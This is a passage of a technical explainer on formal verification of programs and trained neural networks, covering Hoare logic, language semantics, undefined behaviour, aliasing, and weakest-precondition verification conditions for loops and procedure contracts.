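# Formal verification of software and of trained neural networks: what a verifier needs besides an automatic prover

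## What verifying a program means and what a prover cannot supply

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what it is meant to do. A verifier is a tool that takes a program and a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must do, and tries to prove that the program meets the specification on every input the specification allows. Programmers have used such tools since about 1970, on compilers and network software among other things. More recently, researchers have tried to extend the method to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples. In both cases an automatic prover searches for the proof. But a prover works on formulas, and neither a program nor a network is a formula, so much other work is needed before and after the search.

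### Testing and proof

Most programmers check a program by running it on some inputs and looking at the results. Dijkstra, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, worked out what it would take to do this thoroughly for one small component, a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of such integers, about 18 quadrillion. A single multiplication took only some tens of microseconds, and trying every pair would still have taken more than 10,000 years. In its whole working life the circuit would meet a negligible fraction of those pairs, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to come out right. Testing, Dijkstra concluded, serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". (Strictly, there is an exception. A function of one 8-bit number has 256 inputs, and someone who tries them all has proved the point. Hardly any program of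 interest is that small.)

Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability roughly p^N. For a thousand components at 99.9% each, that is about 37%. Dijkstra's remedy was to reason from the mechanism's inner structure rather than treat it as a black box.

The usual form for a claim about all inputs is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of program. P is the precondition, what one may assume before C runs, and Q is the postcondition, what must hold after it. Here is a triple around a program of two lines, in which the sign := means "becomes":

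```
{ x > 10 }
y := x + 1
z := 2 * y
{ z > 22 }
```

Testing the program with x = 11 gives 24 and with x = 50 gives 102, which is some evidence that it is correct. A proof covers every integer above 10. If x is greater than 10, then x + 1 is greater than 11, so 2(x + 1) is greater than 22. A triple is valid if it holds for every starting state. Similarly, the formula "if x > 10 then 2(x + 1) > 22" is valid because it is true for every integer x.

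The notation comes, with the braces in a slightly different place, from Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, a paper of 1969. Its worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with non-negative integers throughout:

```
r := x
q := 0
while y <= r do (r := r - y; q := q + 1)
```

For x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q rises to 3. This is correct, since 17 divided by 5 is 3 with remainder 2. The postcondition is that x = r + y·q and r is less than y. Hoare proved it from the precondition "true", which assumes nothing, so y may be 0. In that case each pass through the loop subtracts nothing from r, q keeps increasing, and the program never stops.

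The triple is still valid, because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare's notation carries the proviso that the program "successfully terminates". This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness. A program that always loops forever satisfies every postcondition, including 0 = 1.

Total correctness also requires the program to finish whenever the precondition holds. Frade and Pinto (2011), in *Verification Conditions for Source-level Imperative Programs*, write it with square brackets, [P] C [Q], and note that it can be proved in two steps, by proving partial correctness and then proving termination separately. The standard way to prove termination is to find a quantity that decreases at every step and cannot decrease forever. In the division program, r is such a quantity once the precondition rules out y = 0, because each pass makes r smaller and r never drops below zero.

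That technique is older than the triple. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces it to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers write assertions at chosen points of a routine, so that a checker could check each one separately, and name a decreasing quantity to show that the routine stops. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, arrived at the same scheme. He attached a proposition to each arrow of a flowchart and specified, for each kind of command, what one must prove to ensure that if the proposition on the way in is true, so is the one on the way out. Floyd credited the proof methods to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn and claimed the formal standard as new. Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text. Floyd had also seen that a machine might do much of the work, with the programmer supplying propositions only for the entrances and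 one arrow in each innermost loop. His student James King built such a system for a 1969 dissertation, and Boyer and Moore, in *Program Verification*, count it as the first mechanical program verifier. Decades later, Hoare, in *The Verifying Compiler, a Grand Challenge for Computing Research*, judged the early attempts at mechanical verification premature.

### What the prover does and what it lacks

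Boyer and Moore describe verifiers in this tradition as having two main parts. One turns the annotated program into formulas, and the other, the prover, searches for a proof that each formula is valid. Jackson (2023), in *Programming language semantics and verification condition generation*, explains that this split is practical because many tools already exist for checking whether formulas are valid, so it is useful to reduce program correctness to that problem. These tools include SMT solvers, the automatic provers behind many present-day verifiers. The formulas they receive no longer contain assignments or loops, so the same prover can be used for any programming language, but everything specific to the program has to come from elsewhere.

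A verifier first needs a definition of what the program means. The algebra above treated x as an ordinary integer. On a machine that stores integers in 32 bits, including a sign bit, and wraps them round when they grow too large, x = 1,073,741,823 makes z equal to −2,147,483,648, and the triple is false. Hoare distinguished three things a machine might do on overflow (stop, stay at the largest value, or wrap round), and the program text does not specify which. A prover can still prove the formula about ideal integers. Somebody has to define what the language does, and Jackson observes that most programming languages are complex and have no formal description.

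Once the program's meaning is defined, the verifier needs a way to translate the triple into formulas, called verification conditions, whose validity implies that the triple holds. This is easy for two assignments but harder for a loop, because nobody knows beforehand how many times it will run. Verifiers handle loops with an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. In the division program the invariant is x = r + y·q. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each pass preserves it by subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q, which increases y·q by y. In most verifiers a person has to come up with the invariant.

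The formulas also need a theory, meaning a set of symbols with fixed meanings and rules, because pure logic does not define symbols such as + or >. Frade and Pinto give the example of a program that computes Fibonacci numbers. Its postcondition is that x equals Fib(n), but Fib has no built-in meaning in a prover. They therefore supply three axioms: Fib(0) is 0, Fib(1) is 1, and every later term is the sum of the two before it. Without these axioms, no prover could finish the proof.

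Frade and Pinto list two reasons why a verification may fail: the program is wrong, or the program is right but its specification misstates what was intended. It is surely more worrying when a faulty specification lets the verification succeed. If the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list passes. The prover cannot detect this error because it has access only to the formula, not to what its writer intended.

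Finally, users need reason to trust the verdict. Hoare made the guarantee conditional on the compiler and hardware behaving as the axioms assume. The verifier is also a program and may have bugs. Boyer and Moore report that engineers, including project monitors at NASA and the US aviation regulator, often ask "Have you verified the verifier?" They reply that asking a machine whether it ever lies would be no more informative than asking a person. They also describe a more useful response, which is to run the prover's output through a primitive checker that people have good reason to trust.

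### Why no verifier settles every case

Even with all of this in place, no verifier can return the right answer for every program and every specification. This limit does not depend on how fast computers are.

Turing supplied the core of the argument in the 1930s. If a program H could tell, for any program and any input, whether the run will ever halt, one could use it to write a second program, D. D would take the text of a program, use H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, then loop forever if it does and stop if it doesn't. D would then halt on its own text if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction. So H cannot exist, and mathematicians call the halting problem undecidable.

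Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to any property of what programs do (as opposed to what their text looks like) that some programs have and others lack. No procedure decides such a property for all programs. For example, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program computes the square of its input. To find out whether a program A halts on input i, one could write a new program that takes a number n, first runs A on i, and then returns n·n. The new program computes squares if and only if A halts on i, so the tool would solve the halting problem.

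The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but it does not make any particular program unprovable. Hoare's formal proof for the division program takes twelve lines. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, while a real computer has finitely many states. In principle one could enumerate them, but there are so many that this would take far longer than Dijkstra's 10,000 years.

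The theorem forces tool builders to choose what to give up. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. For ordinary programs and general properties, no verifier can be both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that never declares anything proved is sound. Suppose a program sets x to 17, carries out a long computation, and then sets x to 18. After the first assignment, x is always 17 only if the computation never finishes. A sound tool that cannot work out whether it finishes has to leave the claim unproved, and if the computation in fact runs forever, the tool's warning is a false alarm. Møller and Schwartzbach's *Static Program Analysis* draws the general lesson that approximation is necessary.

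Bug-finding tools often give up soundness, missing some errors to spare their users false alarms. Some methods handle only programs with finitely many states, which they can explore exhaustively unless there are too many. Deductive verifiers, which build on the work of Floyd and Hoare, mostly give up full automation. As Frade and Pinto explain, people supply the loop invariants and sometimes prove the hardest formulas by hand.

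### Programs that nobody wrote

Everything above assumes that a person wrote the program and had some idea of why it should work. A trained neural network is a different kind of object, a function from numbers to numbers. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the inputs might be the brightness values of the 784 pixels in a small image, and the outputs ten scores, one per digit. The digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

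The function consists of many small units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the products and one more number, the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The most important such function for verification is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, weights 0.5 and −2, and bias 0.25. For the inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 + 0.25 = −0.25, so ReLU outputs 0. For the inputs 5 and 1, the sum is 2.5 − 2 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the output is 0.75. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer usually omits ReLU so that its scores can be negative.

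A digit recogniser with one middle layer of 100 neurons has 79,510 weights and biases. They start as more or less random numbers. A training program then repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures how far the scores are from what they should be, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. People write the training program, decide on the number and size of the layers, and collect the examples, but no one chooses the final weights, which determine how the network behaves.

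In some respects this network is convenient to verify. The arithmetic of each neuron is explicit, and a layered network of this kind has no loops, so it always finishes and the halting problem does not arise. One can even write a triple for it, with a set of images as the precondition and a condition on the ten scores as the postcondition. The difficulty is knowing what conditions to write. For division, the requirement was x = r + y·q with r less than y. For the recogniser, it would be something like "if the image shows a 3, the score for 3 is the highest". Nobody has a formula over 784 brightness values that is true exactly of the images that show a 3, which is why people turned to training on examples.

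A trained network also has little internal structure that a proof could use. Dijkstra wanted programmers to write programs with a useful structure, so that they could convincingly demonstrate that the programs were correct. In the division program, we can explain why each line is there, since subtracting y from r and adding 1 to q together keep the invariant true. The weight of −2 in a trained neuron is there because it lowered the error on the training examples, and usually nobody can give a further reason that would help in a proof.

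## Formal semantics: what the program text means

The two-line program with the postcondition z > 22 was correct for ideal integers and wrong for 32-bit ones, and its text does not specify which kind it uses. A formal semantics does, because it mathematically defines what every program in a language does when run. Without that definition, the program is only a string of characters, and a verifier cannot prove anything about its behavior.

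Most language standards define the grammar precisely but explain the behaviour only in prose. The 190-page official document for P4, a language for programming network switches, is an example. *P4-SpecTec* (Lee, Jeong et al., 2026) quotes its statement that "if" has "standard syntax and semantics familiar from many programming languages". Programmers know roughly what that means, but a prover cannot use it.

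### Rules for running a program

An operational semantics defines a language through rules for running its programs. In the one-step style, a running program is a pair, made up of the code that is still to run and the state, meaning the current value of every variable. Each rule leads from one such pair to the next. Losavio, Paganoni and Furia (2025), in *Model-Based Testing of an Intermediate Verifier Using Executable Operational Semantics*, give rules like this for a small part of Boogie, a language into which some verifiers translate programs. In simplified notation, with s for the state, the rules for assignment and "if" are:

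```
( x := n; rest,  s )                   -->  ( rest,  s with x set to n )
( if true then A else B; rest,  s )    -->  ( A; rest,  s )
( if false then A else B; rest,  s )   -->  ( B; rest,  s )
```

Here n is a number, so other rules must first evaluate any expression on the right of :=. When x is 11, the first step of y := x + 1 replaces x with 11, the second replaces 11 + 1 with 12, and the third sets y to 12. A loop needs only one more rule, which rewrites "while b do A" as "if b then (A; while b do A), else nothing".

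Jackson uses rules that describe a whole run at once, from a starting state s to a final state t. Under these rules, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q} is valid if, for all states s and t, whenever P is true in s and C leads from s to t, Q is true in t. A run that never ends has no final state, so a valid triple guarantees only partial correctness.

Proofs straight from this definition are tedious. Axiomatic rules avoid the tedium by relating triples to one another without mentioning states. This is the rule for assignment:

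```
{ Q with a in place of x }   x := a   { Q }
```

For example, the axiomatic rule for assignment gives {x + 1 > 11} y := x + 1 {y > 11}. In general, the precondition for x := a is the postcondition Q with a in place of x. We can justify this rule by checking it against the operational rule. If a has the value n in the starting state, then after the assignment x has the value n and every other variable is unchanged. Q is now the same claim about x that the precondition was about a, so Q is true if the precondition was true. For "if", the axiomatic rule requires two proofs, one about branch A assuming the condition is true and one about branch B assuming it is false. The operational rules allow only these two ways to execute an "if", so the two proofs cover every run.

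A soundness proof for the logic consists of such an argument for every rule. *A Complete, Formal Semantics for Rust Source Code* (Drodt, 2026) gives one for RustyDL, a logic for programs in the systems language Rust. Drodt first had to write the semantics, because Rust has no official source-level semantics. Different Rust verifiers may therefore interpret the same program in incompatible ways.

### One text, three verdicts

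Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving a range of positions. For this it needs the midpoint between a lower position and a higher one:

```
{ 0 <= lo and lo <= hi }
mid := (lo + hi) / 2
{ lo <= mid and mid <= hi }
```

If integers are unbounded, this triple is valid. The sum lies between 2·lo and 2·hi, so half of it, rounded down, lies between lo and hi. When lo and hi are both 1,500,000,000, the sum is 3,000,000,000 and mid is 1,500,000,000.

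But the largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. In a language such as Java, where sums wrap around on overflow, lo + hi is 3,000,000,000 − 2^32 = −1,294,967,296, so mid is −647,483,648 and the triple is false.

C gives a third verdict. There, overflow of a signed integer is undefined behaviour, which means that the language standard places no requirement on what the program does. It might compute −647,483,648 or some other number, or it might crash. A verifier for C cannot ask whether mid is right, since the language defines no mid for these inputs. It has to demand a proof that the overflow never happens, and no such proof exists under this precondition. (The usual repair is lo + (hi − lo)/2, which is correct under all three readings because no intermediate result exceeds hi.)

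In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe CopilotVerifier, a tool that checks C code that monitors aircraft and other systems while they operate. For x + 42 on signed 32-bit integers, it generates one formula for the result and a second requiring x to be less than 2^31 − 42, so that the addition doesn't overflow.

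### What makes real languages hard

Undefined behaviour includes much more than overflow. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026) gives a Rust program that reads an 8-bit integer from uninitialised memory, then checks that the integer is less than, equal to or greater than 0. The check fails with optimisation on, but passes if the programmer moves a print statement up one line. The compiler optimises on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs, and once a program breaks that assumption, nobody can predict from the source text what the compiled code will do. A verifier therefore has to rule out undefined behaviour for its proofs to apply to the compiled program.

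Even the assignment rule can fail in a language with pointers, which are values that hold memory addresses. Suppose x and y name the same piece of memory, which is called aliasing. The rule gives {y = 5} x := 3 {y = 5}, because x does not occur in the postcondition, but after the assignment y is 3. A semantics for a language with aliasing has to map names to memory locations and locations to values, and the logic needs different rules.

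Compilers optimise code where they can rule out aliasing, which is when two references point to the same place. *Tree Borrows* (Villani, Hostert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Rust function that writes 13 through one reference, writes 20 through another, and then returns the value the first one points to. Rust's type system forbids two such references to the same place, so the compiler can have the function return 13 without reading the memory again. But in blocks marked "unsafe", programmers can bypass the type system and pass the function two references to the same place. The program then prints 20 without the optimisation and 13 with it. To keep the optimisation, the language designers need rules that make the behaviour of this unsafe code undefined while still allowing reasonable unsafe code.

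Two pointers may hold the same address and still differ, because compilers keep track of a pointer's provenance, the block of memory from which the program derived it. In another example from Jung and colleagues, the program takes a pointer to y, adds the distance from y to x, and writes 2 at the resulting address, which is where x is stored. The optimised program still reads the old value of x, because a pointer derived from y may not be used to access x. Provenance is harder to determine when a program converts a pointer to an integer and back. According to *PIP* (2025), under the C committee's Technical Specification 6010, the conversion back to a pointer recreates the provenance of the object at that address. *Strict Capabilities with a PNVI Escape Hatch* (2026) explains that, under models of this family, this may depend on whether the program has earlier exposed the object's address.

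The semantics of a program with several threads also needs a memory model, which defines the values a read may return when other threads are writing. Suppose one thread sets X to 1 and then Y to 1. Under the weakest setting that Rust and C++ offer for such shared variables, a second thread can read the new value of Y and then the old value of X, because the compiler or the processor may reorder the two writes. Even experts get memory models wrong. A 2015 paper by Vafeiadis and colleagues, listed in the bibliography of *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025), states in its title that common compiler optimisations are invalid in the model adopted for C in 2011.

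Floating-point numbers, the usual machine format for fractions, round after every operation, so the order of operations matters. In the common 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. By default, CopilotVerifier does not model this rounding and proves only that two programs apply the same operations to the same numbers in the same order. This method is sound but fragile. In one example from Scott and colleagues, the C compiler had already divided 150 by 255 while the original program still contained the division, so the tool could not prove the two equal.

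Most programs also call code outside the language, for instance to open a file. A verifier can model this code or make assumptions about it. Jung and colleagues modelled enough operating-system functions for their tool Miri to run more than 70% of the tests in over 100,000 Rust libraries. CopilotVerifier makes assumptions, which takes less work. It replaces outside functions with stand-ins and assumes that the real ones do not change the monitor's memory, which the user has to ensure.

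### Writing a semantics and testing it

Nobody can prove that a semantics is correct, because it is itself the definition. People can test it instead by making it executable, running programs on it, and comparing the results with what real compilers produce and what the language's designers intended.

The official standard for WebAssembly, the low-level language that web browsers run alongside JavaScript, has included a formal semantics from the start. The editors also maintained a prose version, which they translated by hand from the formal rules. In March 2025 the language's community group voted to write future editions in SpecTec, a notation for such rules. One source text now yields the formulas, the prose and an interpreter, as Rossberg (2025) explains in *SpecTec has been adopted*. In September WebAssembly (2025) announced version 3.0, the first edition produced this way. The "if"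 rule resembles the one above, except that the condition is a 32-bit integer and the first branch runs when it is not zero. The interpreter passes every applicable test in the official suite, and the developers found ten errors in five proposed extensions, according to *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024). The tests do not check everything, though. When Rossberg wrote, the interpreter still relied on an older one to decode and type-check programs, and the section on basic numeric operations was still handwritten.

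For P4 there was no formal standard to start from. Lee and colleagues had to reconcile the 190-page document with a reference compiler of 300,000 lines and several partial formalisations, and in doing so they found 24 bugs in the document and the compiler. (The file formats for trained neural networks are in much the same position as P4 was.)

Rust still has no complete list of what counts as undefined behaviour. Miri is an interpreter that runs Rust programs and reports undefined behaviour. Miri's developers inferred the rules from how the compiler translates each construct and from long discussions with the compiler team. They report that researchers who compared Miri with compiled programs on generated tests found many compiler bugs and none in Miri.

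Villani and colleagues propose a set of aliasing rules for Rust called Tree Borrows. On the 30,000 most popular Rust libraries, it rejects 54% fewer test cases than an earlier proposal, Stacked Borrows. They also proved in the Rocq proof assistant that most of the optimisations Stacked Borrows allowed remain correct. Both results matter because loosening the rules to accept more existing code can prevent the compiler from making some optimisations.

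Tas and Jacobs (2026) point out in *Towards verifying unsafe Rust programs against Rust's pointer-aliasing restrictions* that Rust's official aliasing rules are neither formal nor final. They add that several verifiers for unsafe Rust, including Verus and RefinedRust, ignore these rules and are therefore unsound. Such a verifier could approve a program that the compiler then breaks. The tool in *Soteria* (2025), however, runs programs on symbolic inputs and checks their aliasing against Tree Borrows.

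The older landmark is CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program does. The proof needs a semantics for C and another for the processor's instructions, and the second contained an error. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) recall in *DafnyCert* that the semantics for PowerPC processors did not limit the width of an immediate field, the part of an instruction that holds a constant. On the real processor, this field typically has 16 bits. The proof was correct, but it applied to a model whose instructions could hold constants too large for any real instruction.

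### Which version of the program to verify

A compiler translates a program in stages, and the program can be verified at any stage. Source code is closest to what the programmer had in mind, so people can follow a proof that gets stuck. But verifying source code requires a semantics for the whole language, and a compiler bug can still produce a program that lacks the proved property.

A proof about machine code does not depend on any compiler, because machine code is what runs. But the compiler has discarded most of the program's structure. As *Formally Verified Binary-level Pointer Analysis* (2025) describes, machine code has no variables, only one flat memory in which any number might be an address. If the program writes to an address unknown to the verifier, the write might have changed almost anything, so the verifier cannot determine the next state.

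Many tools work on a compiler's intermediate code, which has fewer constructs than the source and more structure than machine code. Miri, for example, uses an intermediate form of Rust in which pattern matching has become simple jumps but every value still has its type. However, translation can remove undefined behaviour that was in the source, and a tool that checks only the intermediate code will miss it.

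CopilotVerifier illustrates the benefits of this compromise. NASA engineers write monitors for experimental aircraft, such as drones, in a small language called Copilot, whose compiler translates it into C. One monitor averages the last five temperature readings. In Copilot the readings form an endless stream, while the C program keeps five numbers in an array and overwrites the oldest. The verifier uses Clang, a widely used C compiler, to translate the C into an intermediate code called LLVM. It then proves that the two programs start in matching states and that every step preserves the match. For the temperature monitor, the step requires 44 proofs, 30 of which show that an array index stays within bounds. On other examples the tool exposed bugs, including a sign function that returned 1 for the input 0 in C and 0 in Copilot.

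The team built all this in just under a year, whereas verified compilers such as CompCert have taken several people many years. The drawback is that they have to trust Clang at two points. The first is its translation to LLVM, where a bug could invalidate the proof. The second is the final compilation. The verifier always runs Clang with optimisation off, because at higher settings Clang replaces one-element arrays with plain variables, which the tool cannot match to streams. Users may then compile the monitor again with optimisation on, so the code that runs in flight can differ from the code in the proof. Copilot's developers have experimented with CompCert, which would remove Clang from the trusted base, but at the time it did not support many of their users' processors. CompCert has since added support for two more processor families, and the developers plan to try again.

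## From annotated program to logical formula

Once a language has a semantics, a verifier can turn a program and its specification into verification conditions. The classic method works backwards from the postcondition, calculating what must be true before each statement for the postcondition to hold at the end.

Dijkstra called the result the weakest precondition. For a piece of code S and a postcondition Q, wp(S, Q) is true in exactly the starting states from which no check inside S fails and every run that finishes ends with Q true. It is the weakest because every other precondition that guarantees Q implies it. To verify {P} S {Q}, a prover therefore only has to show that P implies wp(S, Q).

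### Code without loops

Frade and Pinto give these rules, here in simplified notation:

```
wp( x := e,              Q )  =  Q with e in place of x
wp( S; T,                Q )  =  wp( S, wp(T, Q) )
wp( if b then S else T,  Q )  =  (b implies wp(S, Q)) and (not b implies wp(T, Q))
wp( assert e,            Q )  =  e and Q
wp( assume e,            Q )  =  e implies Q
```

The first is the assignment rule from the previous section, which turns the postcondition z > 22 of z := 2 * y into 2 * y > 22. The sequence rule then makes this the postcondition of y := x + 1, which gives 2 * (x + 1) > 22. Adding the precondition gives the formula proved by algebra in the opening section, that x > 10 implies 2 * (x + 1) > 22.

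The program "if x < 0 then y := −x else y := x" computes an absolute value, so its postcondition is y ≥ 0. The rule for "if" gives "x < 0 implies −x ≥ 0, and x ≥ 0 implies x ≥ 0". Both halves are true for every integer, so the program needs no precondition.

A program goes wrong if the condition in an assert is false. An assume tells the verifier to disregard every run in which the condition is false. With the postcondition x > 5, "assert x > 10" has the weakest precondition "x > 10 and x > 5", which simplifies to x > 10. With the same postcondition, "assume x > 10" has the weakest precondition "x > 10 implies x > 5", which is true for every x. Assumptions are useful for giving the prover facts, but they are dangerous because a verifier can prove anything after "assume false".

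### Loops

These rules are not enough for a loop. Treating "while b do C" as an "if" whose first branch runs C and then the whole loop again puts the unknown weakest precondition on both sides of the equation. Tools that give up soundness can stop expanding the loop after a fixed number of passes. Other verifiers use an invariant I and reason by induction. If I is true before the first pass, and every pass that starts with I true ends with I true, then I is true after any number of passes. When the loop stops, I is true and b is false, and together these must imply the postcondition.

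Leino (2014), in *Program Verification via an Intermediate Verification Language*, uses a very small example:

```
{ 0 <= n }
i := 0
while i < n do i := i + 1
{ i = n }
```

With the invariant i ≤ n, the three obligations are:

```
true on entry:          0 <= n                     implies  0 <= n
preserved by a pass:    i <= n and i < n           implies  i + 1 <= n
strong enough at exit:  i <= n and not (i < n)     implies  i = n
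```

The invariant "true" would satisfy the first two and fail the third, because the only fact available at the end would be that i is at least n. The invariant i = 0 holds on entry, but the first pass breaks it. A bad invariant does not affect soundness and, as Frade and Pinto point out, only produces obligations that nobody can prove. Some tools can infer simple invariants automatically.

In practice a verifier replaces the loop with code that has no loop, and applies the rules above to that:

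```
assert I
havoc every variable that the loop changes
assume I
either  assume b;  C;  assert I;  assume false
or      assume not b
```

"Havoc" gives a variable an arbitrary value, and the verifier has to check both the "either" and the "or" branch. The first assert is the entry obligation. After the havoc, the state could be the one at the start of any pass through the loop, and the "either" branch checks that one pass from there preserves I. That branch then ends in "assume false" because nothing remains to check on it. The "or" branch continues with the code after the loop. The verifier retains only the information in I about the changed variables, so programmers often have to include facts that seem too obvious to mention in an invariant.

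None of this shows that the loop ends. To prove that it does, the programmer also names a measure R, a decreasing quantity like r in the division program. *Building Deductive Program Verifiers* (Müller, 2023) presents an encoding in which each pass begins with "assert 0 ≤ R" and saves the value of R, then ends with an assert that R is now smaller than the saved value. In the example, R can be n − i, which is positive whenever a pass begins, since i < n, and decreases by 1 when the pass adds 1 to i.

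### A complete example

Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, a paper about an SMT solver for program verification, follow one function through the whole process. It returns an upper bound for a list of integers. The original is in Rust, with annotations for a verifier called Verus. In plainer notation it reads:

```
function upper_bound(a) returns ub
ensures  for all j:  0 <= j < len(a)  implies  a[j] <= ub

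ub := 0
for i from 0 up to but not including len(a)
    invariant  for all j:  0 <= j < i  implies  a[j] <= ub
    if a[i] > ub then ub := a[i]
```

The invariant is the postcondition restricted to the elements that the loop has already visited. On the list [3, 7, 2], the run goes like this:

| | i | ub | Elements that must be ≤ ub |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | 0 | 0 | none |
| After the first pass | 1 | 3 | 3 |
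| After the second pass | 2 | 7 | 3, 7 |
| After the third pass | 3 | 7 | 3, 7, 2 |

The function returns 7. The measure len(a) − i takes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. For an arbitrary list, the three obligations are as follows, where ub' is the value of ub after the pass:

```
Entry:      for all j:  0 <= j < 0  implies  a[j] <= 0

Preserved:  if    0 <= i < len(a)
            and   for all j:  0 <= j < i  implies  a[j] <= ub
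            and   ub' = (a[i] if a[i] > ub, otherwise ub)
            then  for all j:  0 <= j < i + 1  implies  a[j] <= ub'

Exit:       if    i = len(a)
            and   for all j:  0 <= j < i  implies  a[j] <= ub
            then  for all j:  0 <= j < len(a)  implies  a[j] <= ub
```

Only the middle formula takes work to prove. The entry formula is true because no j is both at least 0 and less than 0, and the exit formula is true because i and len(a) are equal.

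Suppose it were false. Then for some list and some i, the three assumptions hold but a[k] > ub' for some k with 0 ≤ k < i + 1. By definition, ub' is the larger of a[i] and ub. If k < i, the old invariant gives a[k] ≤ ub ≤ ub', a contradiction. Otherwise k = i, since k is an integer below i + 1, so a[k] = a[i] ≤ ub', which is also a contradiction. Therefore every pass preserves the invariant.

Verus sends each obligation to the solver as a separate query. The query contains the assumptions and the negation of the conclusion, so the answer "unsat" means the obligation is valid. The query for the middle formula is about 6,000 lines because Verus puts many axioms about vectors and other standard constructs before the formula.

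### Contracts and calls

Most verifiers work modularly, checking each procedure separately. Every procedure has a contract, made up of a precondition and a postcondition. The verifier checks the body once against the contract, and at each call it uses only the contract. It replaces the call with an assert of the precondition, a havoc of the result and an assume of the postcondition. If the verifier instead copied the body into every place that calls the procedure, the formulas would become huge, and the proof of a caller would break whenever someone rewrote the procedure. Sometimes the body isn't even available to copy.

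The caller then knows no more than the contract states:

```
m := upper_bound([3, 7, 2])
assert m >= 7
assert m = 7
```

The first assert succeeds because the postcondition guarantees that m is at least as large as every element. The second fails because the contract would also allow m to be 8 or 1,000, even though m is 7 when the program runs.

When checking a recursive procedure, a verifier may assume the procedure's own contract at the inner call. Müller notes that this is not circular for programs that terminate. The innermost call makes no further calls, so its correctness does not depend on the assumption, and the correctness of the outer calls follows from it in turn. The proof that a recursion's measure decreases can also depend on the contract. Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, use McCarthy's 91 function, a classic test of this.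 For n above 100, the function returns n − 10. Otherwise it calls itself on n + 11 and then on the result. The second call is closer to stopping only if that result is larger than n, which the verifier can establish only from the postcondition of the first call.

### What a call leaves unchanged

A small example adapted from Müller shows a problem that contracts create. Objects have two fields, f and g, and the procedure set(p, v) assigns v to p.f. Its postcondition is p.f = v.

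```
x.g := 3
set(x, 5)
assert x.g = 3
```

The assert is true because set never changes g, but the verifier cannot prove this because the contract does not mention g. Checking the body of set would give up modularity. Adding "g stays the same" to the postcondition works until someone adds a field h, and then every contract in the program needs another line, a difficulty known as the frame problem.

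One solution is a frame condition, a list of what a procedure may change. Everything else stays as it was. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the keyword "modifies" for this. Nezamabadi and colleagues show a procedure that swaps two elements of an array:

```
method Swap(a, i, j)
requires  0 <= i < a.Length  and  0 <= j < a.Length
ensures   a[i] = old(a[j])  and  a[j] = old(a[i])
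modifies  a
```

Here "old" refers to the value before the call. Since the frame condition allows changes to the whole array, the verifier cannot prove that element 2 is unchanged after a call that swaps elements 0 and 1. The postcondition would have to include that.

Frame conditions leave aliasing to the prover. If a call may change x.f and the caller needs y.f to stay the same, the prover has to show that x and y are different objects. Arrays raise the same difficulty even without a call. For u[j] > 100 to hold after u[i] := 10, Frade and Pinto give the weakest precondition as "i = j implies 10 > 100, and i ≠ j implies u[j] > 100". The heap, the memory where a program keeps its objects, behaves like one big array, so a program with many pointers produces many such case distinctions.

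Separation logic avoids most of them by making access part of the assertions. In the version that Müller teaches, each memory location has a permission. A procedure may read or write x.f only while it holds the permission, written acc(x.f), and nobody can duplicate one. The sign * joins two assertions that need separate permissions, so acc(x.f) * acc(y.f) can be true only if x and y are different objects. This leads to the frame rule:

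```
if  {P} S {Q}  then  {P * R} S {Q * R}
```

R can be any assertion that includes the permissions for the memory it describes and mentions no local variable that S assigns. Suppose the verifier has established that y.f = 7 and that a caller holds acc(x.f) and acc(y.f). The caller gives up acc(x.f) when it calls set(x, 5) and gets it back when the call returns. It keeps acc(y.f) throughout, so y.f is still 7, and no separate proof that x ≠ y is needed. This method requires more annotation. For a linked list of unknown length, the programmer defines a recursive predicate that holds the permissions to all the nodes, and writes explicit "unfold" and "fold" statements to access a node's permissions and then restore the predicate.

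Rust's type system already handles much of this. The real signature of upper_bound takes a &Vec<i32>, a shared reference that lets the function read the vector but not change it. The caller therefore knows, without a frame condition, that the vector is unchanged after the call. A function that needs to change its argument takes an exclusive reference instead, and the compiler ensures that no other usable reference to the same data exists in the meantime. These guarantees require no extra proof, but they cover only programs that the compiler accepts. Exceptions include special types that allow changes through shared references and the "unsafe" blocks described in the previous section.

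### Keeping the formula small

The rule for "if" can make the formula very large because Q appears twice on the right-hand side. Ten "if" statements before a check produce 1,024 copies of that check, and twenty produce more than a million. Assignments can have a similar effect, because their rule copies e into every place where x occurs.

Giving Q a short name and writing the name twice makes the formula shorter but doesn't remove the repeated proof work. Leino (2004) explains in *Efficient weakest preconditions* that a prover that handles the two halves of an "and" one after the other still proves Q twice.

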